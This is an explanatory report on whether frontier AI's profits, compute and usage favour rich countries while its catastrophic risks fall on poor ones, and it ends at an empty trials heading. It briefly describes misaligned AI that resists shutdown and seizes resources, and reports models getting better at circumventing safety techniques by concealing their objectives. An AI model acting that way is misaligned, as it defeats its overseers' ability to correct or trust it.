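# The unequal distribution of frontier AI's benefits and risks between rich and poor countries

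## The argument and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and they and their home countries expect to collect most of the profit. Some of the people who run these companies also believe that AI could cause a global disaster, which would affect billions of people who have no part in building it. Several writers on AI policy consider this unjust to poor countries. A bolder claim, which builds on theirs, is that anyone who wants to help the world's poor should treat making AI safer as a priority.

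In October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company described people misusing AI to cause harm and AI systems doing harm on their own, at scale. It also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power between countries as well as within them, and that the losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the insurance industry could cover.

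Companies must disclose risks before they sell shares, and they lose little by listing too many, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Still, the list is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Investors who find the danger too great can decline to buy the shares, but most people have no way to opt out of the danger itself, and if insurers cannot cover the losses, victims cannot count on compensation.

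### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a few developers can afford to build. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned developers and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese-owned ones. These developers depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than 0.1%, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

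Developing countries are those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Each July, the bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026). About 6.8 billion people live in the low- and middle-income groups (World Bank, *World Development Report 2026*, 2026). These countries include China, which remains upper-middle income (Venditti, *Mapped*, 2026), so a country can be "developing" and still build frontier AI.

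The label also describes national averages, which can rise without anyone getting richer. Togo moved from low to lower-middle income in July 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 percent, which raised income per head. And most people in developing countries are not extremely poor. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites the figure that about one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day, which is roughly 800 million people. Claims about who bears the risk from AI usually concern all 6.8 billion people in developing countries, while charities that fight global poverty focus mostly on the poorest.

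An AI catastrophe is an event that AI causes or enables and that kills or permanently harms a very large number of people, possibly everyone. It could begin with terrorists using a model to design a pathogen, for example, or with a system pursuing goals its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. AI risk reduction is research, policy and monitoring meant to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. It excludes cheaper AI access for poor countries and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which may be good causes but don't lower the chance of a catastrophe.

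### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The gains from frontier AI go mainly to wealthy firms and states.
2. The risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everyone, and perhaps hardest on the poor.
3. Most of the people at risk have no say in the decisions that create it.
4. To impose a risk on people on such terms is unjust.
5. The risk is large enough, and people can reduce it cheaply enough, for work on it to compete with aid.

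Conclusion: people whose concern is the global poor should treat AI risk reduction as a priority.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the world, premise 4 is a moral judgement, and premise 5 compares two ways of using money and effort.

Premise 1 is about how AI's benefits are shared, so evidence of large gains in poor countries would not refute it. The World Bank is optimistic about AI in poor countries, and its chief economist, Indermit Gill, holds that they have more to gain from it and less to fear than rich ones. Yet the bank also warned, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for the same report, that AI could widen the gaps between countries unless governments act. The two positions are compatible, because a farmer in the Indian state of Telangana may save up to $560 with an AI weather forecast while most of the income from AI goes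 to shareholders in California. Evidence of large gains in poor countries would weaken premise 4, however, because people who benefit from a risky activity have weaker grounds for objecting to it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to its invention. They distinguish this from a claim to a say in governing the technology and from a demand for measures to control its risks, though they think both of those are probably justified too. If developers gave every poor country free access to their best models, they would go a long way towards answering the complaint behind premise 1, but those countries would remain just as exposed to a catastrophe, with no more influence over it.

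Premise 2 makes one claim about who would be harmed and another about how badly. A disaster that kills everyone cannot fall harder on the poor, so "perhaps hardest" can only apply to catastrophes that some people survive.

Barkett (2026) offers evidence for premise 3 in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett found that the essays present people suffering from disease and poverty in the developing world as beneficiaries of AI, with no part in deciding what future it should bring. This shows how two executives write, but not whether poor countries lack influence in practice, which depends on laws, treaties and markets. People in rich countries can also lack a say, since Norwegian voters, for example, do not elect the American officials who regulate OpenAI.

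Premise 4 needs some care because people impose risks on one another all the time. To impose a risk is to create a chance of harm to others, whether or not the harm occurs, as drivers do to pedestrians. If frontier AI is different, the difference must lie in the terms on which the risk is imposed: who gains, who consents and who pays for any harm. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these matters.

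As for premise 5, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Even if Amodei is right, a donor still needs to know how much a given sum would lower that chance.

### Two routes to the conclusion

There are two routes from the five premises to the conclusion. One uses premise 4 and the other uses premise 5, so the conclusion can still follow if one of those two premises is false.

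One argument for making this a priority appeals to justice. If premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 4 is right about what follows, developers are wronging people in poor countries now, before any disaster has happened. But this makes stopping the wrong a priority only if people who care about the poor should put it ahead of meeting other needs, a step the numbered list leaves out. Many would reject that step. Contractualism is the moral theory on which an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to do good effectively, concluded that contractualism does not require putting injustices ahead of the needs of badly off strangers. They also found that it is more favourable to helping the global poor than to projects to prevent human extinction. A contractualist could therefore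 accept premise 4 and still give to malaria charities.

The other route relies on cost-effectiveness and needs only premises 2 and 5. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. Premises 1, 3 and 4 would not apply, because nobody would be profiting from the asteroid or have imposed it on anyone. Deflecting it might still be the best use of a poverty charity's money, since most of the people it would kill live in developing countries.

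Suppose developers are treating the poor unjustly, but the chance of a catastrophe is tiny or nobody knows how to lower it. The poor would still have a just complaint, but a donor with a thousand dollars would do more good by buying bed nets than by trying to reduce the risk.

Who should act also depends on the argument. If the problem is injustice, the developers who create the risk and the governments that permit it have the first duty to fix it. If the reason to act is that reducing AI risk does more good per dollar, that reason applies to anyone with money to give.

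Gill rejects the conclusion, at least for governments in poor countries. In the foreword to the World Development Report, he advises them to let the rich world worry about whether AI will doom humanity and to concentrate on not missing another technological revolution. He notes that Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the first Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. Gill is proposing a division of labour, without claiming that the danger is imaginary. The justice route partly supports this, since those who create a danger ought to pay for reducing it. But the advice is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because a government that leaves the worrying to rich countries also leaves the decisions to them. Nor does the advice help donors in rich countries choose what to fund.

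### Who has argued along these lines

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that Global South countries that look like bystanders to catastrophic AI risk could still influence how the world governs it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made a fuller case for poor countries to take the risk seriously in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define the Global South as more than 130 countries, excluding China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore, and "highly capable AI" as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision.

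They describe six ways in which such systems could harm people in these countries.

1. A harsher economy. Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour. If AI does the work of call centres and, with better robots, of factories, companies in rich countries may bring that work home.
2. More damaging armed conflict. Autonomous weapons and AI-designed pathogens could reach governments and rebels through foreign backers, smugglers or adapted commercial products.
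3. Lasting authoritarian rule. AI makes surveillance and censorship cheap, and many countries have weak courts and little data protection to set against it.
4. Manipulation on a new scale. Surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich ones, which may make people there easier to deceive.
5. Cultural subordination. Developers train models mostly on Western text and correct them by Western judgements, so the models may spread Western norms wherever people use them.
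6. Mass death, possibly extinction, if misaligned systems resist shutdown, gather resources and come to treat people as an obstacle.

In each of the first five items, the paper pairs an ability of AI with a weakness common in poor countries to support its claim that the harm would fall disproportionately on those countries. It does not pair mass death with any such weakness. Misalignment is a fault in the AI system, and Abungu and colleagues give no reason why its victims would be poor in particular. They do call mass casualties in the Global South "particularly unjust" when the technology comes from, and mainly benefits, the Global North. That claim is close to a combination of premises 1, 2 and 4, but they offer no theory of justice to support it.

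Abungu and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on domestic law. A government can try to block a foreign AI service, but its citizens can get around the block with a virtual private network, and the data centres may lie outside its jurisdiction. Abungu and colleagues therefore want governments to influence frontier AI while companies are still developing it, by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI specifically, addressing its risks in national and regional policy, and forming coalitions that press the leading companies and Western states. They also want researchers and civil society groups to lobby their own governments and Western ones. They do not ask donors to move money out of aid, and they do not compare aid with the measures they propose, so premise 5 needs another source.

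The paper's picture of AI is out of date. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues expected highly capable systems in five to ten years. Their example of an AI agent acting in the world was one that ordered a pizza by telephone, and their evidence of misalignment came from small cases, such as a program that wins a game by exploiting a glitch. By October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It also reported that the models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. These developments make the paper's warning more urgent and leave governments less time than Abungu and colleagues expected.

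Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, begin from another worry, that people in poor countries may cease to matter to the world economy. They suppose that AI systems will increasingly decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, and will favour people whose identity and transactions they can verify. A street vendor who deals in cash leaves few records. Once a lender's system turns her down, she leaves even fewer, which makes it harder for her to be accepted later. She loses her place in the economy even though AI has not automated her job.

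In the best case Lechuga López and Lara describe, location stops mattering, and a child in a remote village gets the same quality of teaching and diagnosis as one in a rich city. In the worst case, a few regions or individuals own systems that can do nearly all work, and they no longer need the labour or markets of the Global South. This would differ from colonialism, in which the colonial powers needed the people they exploited. Lechuga López and Lara think a middle course is most likely, in which AI enriches those who already have money and infrastructure, including well-connected elites in poor countries, while informal workers drift further from the institutions that allocate resources. Lechuga López and Lara do not test these predictions. Their world maps of income, corruption and population show existing inequality but not how AI will change it, so their ranking of the three futures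 is a judgement.

None of these futures has to involve deaths, so the paper supports premise 1 but has little bearing on premise 2. It also bears on premise 3, because if rich economies stop needing poor countries' workers and customers, poor countries will lose their bargaining power and find it harder to win a say in frontier AI than they do now.

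## Which countries own the computing power and earn the revenue

Premise 1, that the gains from frontier AI go mainly to wealthy firms and states, is partly about money. People often test it by the share of the world's AI hardware located in the United States, but that figure doesn't show who owns the hardware, who uses it or who profits from its sale. A chip can be in a Malaysian data centre, belong to a Singaporean company and run a program for a Chinese customer, while most of the profit on its sale goes to shareholders of Nvidia, the American company that designed it.

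A country's companies can have a much larger or smaller role in the AI supply chain than its territory does. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine of them, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies have a link to only one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including assembling and testing chips for other companies.

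### Where the chips are

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, where nearly four in five of the world's people live. The American share is growing. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

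Epoch AI published these estimates in October 2026 and based them on customs records. Plants in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, by mounting the finished silicon together with its memory so that it can go into a server. Most of the chips are then exported, so they appear in customs records. Epoch AI combines those records with data on domestic production, which matters mainly for China. So far its effect is small, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The estimates also account for how powerful the chips are. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

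Customs records can misstate trade in AI chips because no customs code is specific to them. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* uses three codes that also cover ordinary servers and parts and that miss some AI products. Two countries can also record the same trade under different codes, which can make comparisons based on a single code misleading. In July 2025 American customs recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under it. The two countries' totals across all three codes were close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion.

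Chips also travel inside other goods. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that recorded chip imports and domestic production together account for only about half of the chips Americans use. The rest presumably arrive inside servers, phones and cars.

The country that imports a chip may not be the country that uses it, either. United Nations statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip that passes through one to the other counts as an import twice. In late 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) cites in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

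Trade records also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to estimate smuggling by all routes. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute.

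Smuggling therefore greatly changes estimates of China's computing power but hardly affects the comparison between rich and poor countries. The central estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, and even the top of the range would be around 7 percent. Correcting for smuggling would also lower the figures for countries such as Malaysia, since some of the chips they imported did not stay there.

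Epoch AI's list of large AI computing clusters, which does not depend on customs data, gives a similar picture. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' combined performance and China had 15 percent. Counts of data centres are much less useful because they don't reflect a building's size or what is in it. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 449 in China and 153 in India, yet Germany has only a marginal share of the large AI clusters.

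### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five designers and misses some owners. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents using the chip's top speed on one type of low-precision arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how much useful work the chip can do.

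It is partly a coincidence that this number is so close to the 72 percent of new compute that went to the United States. The five companies own data centres abroad, and other companies own chips in America, including xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

xAI is unusual among frontier developers in owning so much hardware. Most of the others rent, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A large part of what users pay an AI developer therefore passes straight through to the companies that own the chips.

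Renting also lets a country use AI chips without having any. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the same clusters, notes that many of them are open to remote customers through the cloud, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. A start-up in Lagos can rent time on a server in Virginia. As of April 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips outside China that they could not lawfully import. Poor countries could therefore use more of the world's computing power than their tiny share of its chips suggests. But the rent goes to the owner, and the owner's government can change the rules on who may rent.

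Epoch AI's figures cover only five leading developers, so they can't show poor countries' share of AI use. Adoption rates are a better guide.

### Who builds the models and who invests

American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five, according to Stanford HAI. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. China is the only developing country on the list. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42 of the releases.

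These numbers are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI, which supplies the data, picks models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, and counts a model towards a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. "Notable" also covers more models than "frontier". A list of only frontier models would probably be even more concentrated, since they cost more to build.

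Private investment is more unequal. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the same index. California alone received $218 billion. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* puts the world total at $344.7 billion. The United States received about 83 percent of that, and all countries other than the United States and China together received about 13 percent.

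Private investment understates China's spending on AI because state funds also pay for AI there, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* notes. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates China's whole buildout at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, with $139 billion of capital spending expected in 2026. By that estimate, the United States outspends China by about six to one, compared with 23 to one when only private investment is counted.

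Africa's 54 countries received 0.05 percent of private AI investment in 2024, according to *AI risks making global inequality worse* (Kraus, 2025), a newsletter from the anti-poverty campaign ONE. Of more than 2,000 AI companies that won funding for the first time that year, nine were African, four of them South African. Kraus attributes both findings to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Total private investment in 2024 was less than half the 2025 level, according to the AI Index, so 0.05 percent would be less than $90 million. A few large deals could have multiplied that amount since, but even a twentyfold rise in Africa's share would bring it only to 1 percent, and the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

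### Who earns the revenue

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined. The estimates for each company come from 张's summary of that report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, and are annualised, meaning they scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year.

| Company | Home country | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
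|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | China | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | China | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | China | $0.8 billion |

Rhodium Group's own estimates, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), are almost the same, except that the figure for DeepSeek is half as large.

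The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of access to their models and leave out what AI adds to their advertising and cloud businesses. Anthropic's figure is high relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic books the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI books only its cut, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold difference.

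Quality doesn't explain Chinese developers' lower revenue either, since their models are only months behind American ones, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). One cause is that Chinese developers usually release open-weight models, which other companies can download and sell. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash this way in August 2026. Within three weeks, 26 other companies were selling access to it, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had fallen from 88 to 22 percent. 张 reports that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. The rest goes to whoever runs the chips, while users benefit from lower prices. A poor country can therefore get cheap AI from a Chinese developer without much of the money going to China, but it keeps the money only if a local company runs the model.

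### Where one subscription payment goes

Suppose a woman in Nairobi pays $20 a month, the starting price of ChatGPT Plus, for a chatbot, and Kenya adds 16 percent value-added tax. The Kenyan government gets $3.20 a month if the company registers there and hands over the tax. She pays the tax on top of the price, so none of it comes out of the company's profit.

Kenya has difficulty taxing the profits of foreign chatbot companies. Under the usual international rules, a government can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence in the country, such as an office, and a chatbot company can sell to Kenyans without one. Some governments instead tax foreign digital companies on their local sales, despite American objections. A 3 percent tax of this kind would raise 60 cents on a $20 sale.

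The rest of the $20 leaves the country. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, about three-fifths of its annualised revenue. If the chatbot company spends the same share, about $12 goes to the owners of the chips it uses, such as Amazon or Google. They pay Nvidia for hardware, and Nvidia pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture it. The $12 is an average over the whole business, including the cost of training future models, and answering one user's questions may cost much less.

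The remaining $8 covers salaries, mostly in California, and other costs, and whatever is left is profit. The American government taxes the salaries now, but it collects little corporate income tax from a developer that is still losing money. Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the company sells through a subsidiary in a third country, the government there may also be able to tax part of any profit.

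Shareholders gain when a company's valuation rises, even before it makes a profit. In September 2026 investors valued OpenAI at 34 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, according to China Money Network. Those multiples put each company's value above $1.3 trillion. The owners include founders, employees, investment funds and some of the companies that rent out the chips, including Microsoft at OpenAI and Amazon and Google at Anthropic. Governments generally tax such gains where the shareholder lives, so Kenya generally collects tax on them only if its residents own shares.

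Kenya's treasury ends up with a few dollars, and the user has a service that may be worth far more to her than $20.

### Suppliers in Asia and investors from the Gulf

The United States doesn't keep all this money, because it buys much of its hardware from abroad. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) found that these products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025. Imports of them grew 73 percent from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew 3 percent. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly every leading AI chip, and two of the three leading makers of memory for these chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

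Taiwan and South Korea are rich, however, so their earnings support the claim that the gains go to wealthy places. Vietnam and Mexico are better counterexamples. Between early 2022 and mid-2025, their exports of AI-related goods slightly more than doubled in the Federal Reserve data, while Taiwan's grew about fivefold. The doubling overstates what Vietnam and Mexico earned, because trade statistics record the full value of an exported server, including the expensive imported chips inside it. The two countries keep the wages, some taxes and whatever profit local owners make.

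China has a stronger position as a supplier of materials for AI than as a seller of AI. It holds about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). Poorer countries that export other minerals for chips and data centres also earn some revenue, but mining does harm there too.

Some Gulf states are investing in computing power and hosting it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. G42, another Emirati company, is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with several American partners. The distribution of capacity between countries could change a lot if owners complete the clusters they had planned as of mid-2025. Excluding China, where data on plans are scarce, the United States had 83 percent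 of the capacity on Epoch AI's cluster list in July 2025. When planned capacity through 2030 is included, its share falls to 54 percent, by the Federal Reserve's figures, and the share of countries outside the United States and the European Union rises from 12 percent to 43 percent.

That shift depends heavily on one project. Epoch AI lists the Abu Dhabi campus with a capacity equal to about three-fifths of the total for those other countries, but calls the number a very rough estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI also warned that the war in Iran could disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich, so success there would spread ownership among wealthy countries. India is a better test of whether ownership can spread to poorer ones. Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, where an Indian company would own the chips and earn the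 rental income, although Nvidia would still profit from selling them.

### Rich against poor, or two countries against the rest

Most rich countries don't build frontier AI. The European Union had about 4 percent of the capacity on the cluster list in July 2025, and Japan and Germany, once leaders in supercomputing, now play a marginal role. China, a developing country, has far more compute than Japan or Germany and released six times as many notable models in 2025 as South Korea, the next-highest country. The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in building models, while the United States alone dominates revenue and private investment, with China a distant second.

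Rich countries that build no frontier models can still share in the income. Dutch and Swiss companies sell to the chip industry, sovereign wealth funds buy stakes in AI companies, and a Norwegian pensioner may own Nvidia shares through a fund. Poor countries mostly lack the companies and savings to do the same, and few of their citizens own foreign shares.

So premise 1 is right about income, but "wealthy states" is too broad. The money goes mainly to American companies and their shareholders, and then to suppliers and investors in a few other economies, most of them rich. Germans are also left out of most of the profit from frontier AI, so exclusion alone can't explain why the arrangement would wrong people in poor countries in particular. The explanation has to include their poverty, which leaves them with fewer ways to get a share and less to fall back on without one.

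About 1.4 billion of the developing world's 6.8 billion people live in China, whose companies develop frontier models and whose government taxes and regulates those companies. The argument that people in developing countries are excluded from frontier AI is much stronger for the other 5.4 billion.

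## What people in poorer countries gain from using AI

Tracking where AI revenue goes leaves out what people get for their money. The woman in Nairobi who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gets none of the developer's profit, but presumably she pays because the service is worth more than $20 to her. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and for past inventions it has usually been far larger than the inventor's profit. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows that pattern, premise 1 is true of AI's income, but we can infer little from it about most of AI's benefits.

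The objection is even stronger for poor people. A parent in Boston who asks a chatbot about a child's fever could have phoned a nurse instead, while a parent in a village hours from the nearest clinic may have had nobody to ask. Even consumer surplus would understate the second parent's gain, because someone living on $3 a day can't pay much for anything, however useful. How much this weakens premise 1 depends on how many people in poor countries use AI and what it does for them.

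### How many people use it

Microsoft publishes the broadest cross-country estimates of adoption, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the rate at 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. A September 2026 edition raised both figures slightly, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). In these reports, the North means wealthy industrialised countries and the South means developing ones, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

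| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI adoption grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South over the period in the table, so the ratio between them barely moved. The gap in percentage points widened, which means more people in the South are missing out, relative to the North, than a year earlier. Microsoft calls this a widening divide and says that adoption in the North is growing more than twice as fast. That was true in percentage points at the start of 2026, when the North gained 2.8 and the South 1.3, but relative to their starting levels, the North grew by 11 percent and the South by 9 percent.

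The averages also imply that most AI users, about two-thirds of the world total, live in the South. The world average can be 18.8 percent only if the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, and a share that large must include China.

These figures are estimates, and they are least reliable for the poorest countries. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft explain the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They start with Windows users who share diagnostic data with the company, and calculate what proportion of them visit services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. They multiply this by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. They then scale the result up to include phones, assuming that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use.

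That last step matters most where people own a phone but no computer, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are hard to validate. If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead, which lowers the estimate in the places that rely most on phones. Many African countries have no figure of their own. In the 2025 data, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have an adoption rate of 8.71 percent because the method pools them into one region. The data therefore can't show whether Nigerians use AI more than Malians, though they can show that rich countries use it far more than poor ones.

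### Why richer countries use it more

Anthropic's records of its own chatbot, Claude, are a narrower but more direct source. Anthropic (2025) found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tends to have 0.7 percent more Claude use per working-age person. If this relationship holds over large differences in income, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per working-age person (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2). That gap is smaller than the one in income but still large.

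In January 2026 Anthropic repeated that income explains uneven adoption well. Strauss (2026) challenged this in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, using the same data. Strauss split 114 countries into three equal groups by income and found that 1 percent higher income went with 0.76 percent higher use in the poorest group, 0.44 percent in the middle group and 0.63 percent in the richest. Income explained only about 17 percent of the variation in the middle group once Strauss excluded the Seychelles, an extreme outlier whose traffic probably comes largely from people hiding their real location. In a companion post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss concluded that the relationship "largely evaporates" for middle-income countries.

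This is too strong. At an elasticity of 0.44, a country with a quarter of another's income would still have only about 54 percent as much use, compared with 38 percent at Anthropic's 0.7. Income will also explain less of the difference in use among countries chosen for having similar incomes. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries use AI more than their wealth predicts, but a weaker relationship between income and use within the group doesn't show this.

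The grouping also limits what the result means for poor people. The middle group runs from South Africa to Poland, which the World Bank counts as high-income. India and Indonesia are in the poorest group, where the relationship is slightly stronger than Anthropic's average, and China is missing from the data. Strauss argues more convincingly that Claude use doesn't represent all AI use, since people in some countries may prefer ChatGPT. But Misra and colleagues, whose data cover most of the major chatbots, also found that richer countries use AI more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between income and adoption.

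Part of the explanation is that many people in poor countries are not online. Misra and colleagues had national estimates for 111 countries. In the 15 with the lowest internet use, 9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with an average of 17 percent across all 111. Among people with internet access, 23 percent used AI in the 15 countries and 20 percent elsewhere. In Pakistan, the rate was 10 percent overall but 33 percent among those online. The comparison among internet users somewhat favors the poorer countries, because the people who get online first there tend to be richer and better educated than those still offline.

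Digital skills also matter. By Microsoft's figures, 48 percent of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70 percent in the North. If the South had the same share of skilled people as the North, and they used AI at the rate skilled people in the South do now, adoption there would have been about 22 percent in early 2026 instead of 15, closing a little over half of the gap. The rest must come from other factors, such as the cost of a subscription, the languages a model handles well, and whether people do the kind of work it helps with.

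Language is already becoming less of a barrier to using AI. Twelve of the 15 countries where adoption grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, and Microsoft attributes much of this to models that work better in Asian languages. The list includes Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia as well as South Korea and Japan. Growth from a low base adds few users, though. Cambodia's adoption rose by a quarter, to only about 6 percent.

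### Who the users are

Software development was the most common use of Claude in every country Anthropic tracked, and it made up a larger share of use in countries with lower adoption, so the typical user is not a parent in a village without a clinic. Fan and Nguyen (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, used five rounds of Anthropic's data to study the labour costs that AI saves around the world. They estimated that virtually all of the value in developing economies came from a small group of professionals. India accounts for 5.8 percent of Claude use, the second-largest share of any country, but Anthropic notes that use there is concentrated too.

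The advantage of early users may last. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, by about four percentage points after allowing for task, language and country. People may learn with practice, and if so, countries that adopt late will start behind. It could also be that capable people signed up first and disappointed ones left. The report also found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person had increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45 to 48 percent.

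Data on users leave out people who benefit from AI without using it themselves, such as a patient whose nurse consults a model or a farmer who receives a forecast by text message. Trials provide better evidence about these people.

### What trials have found

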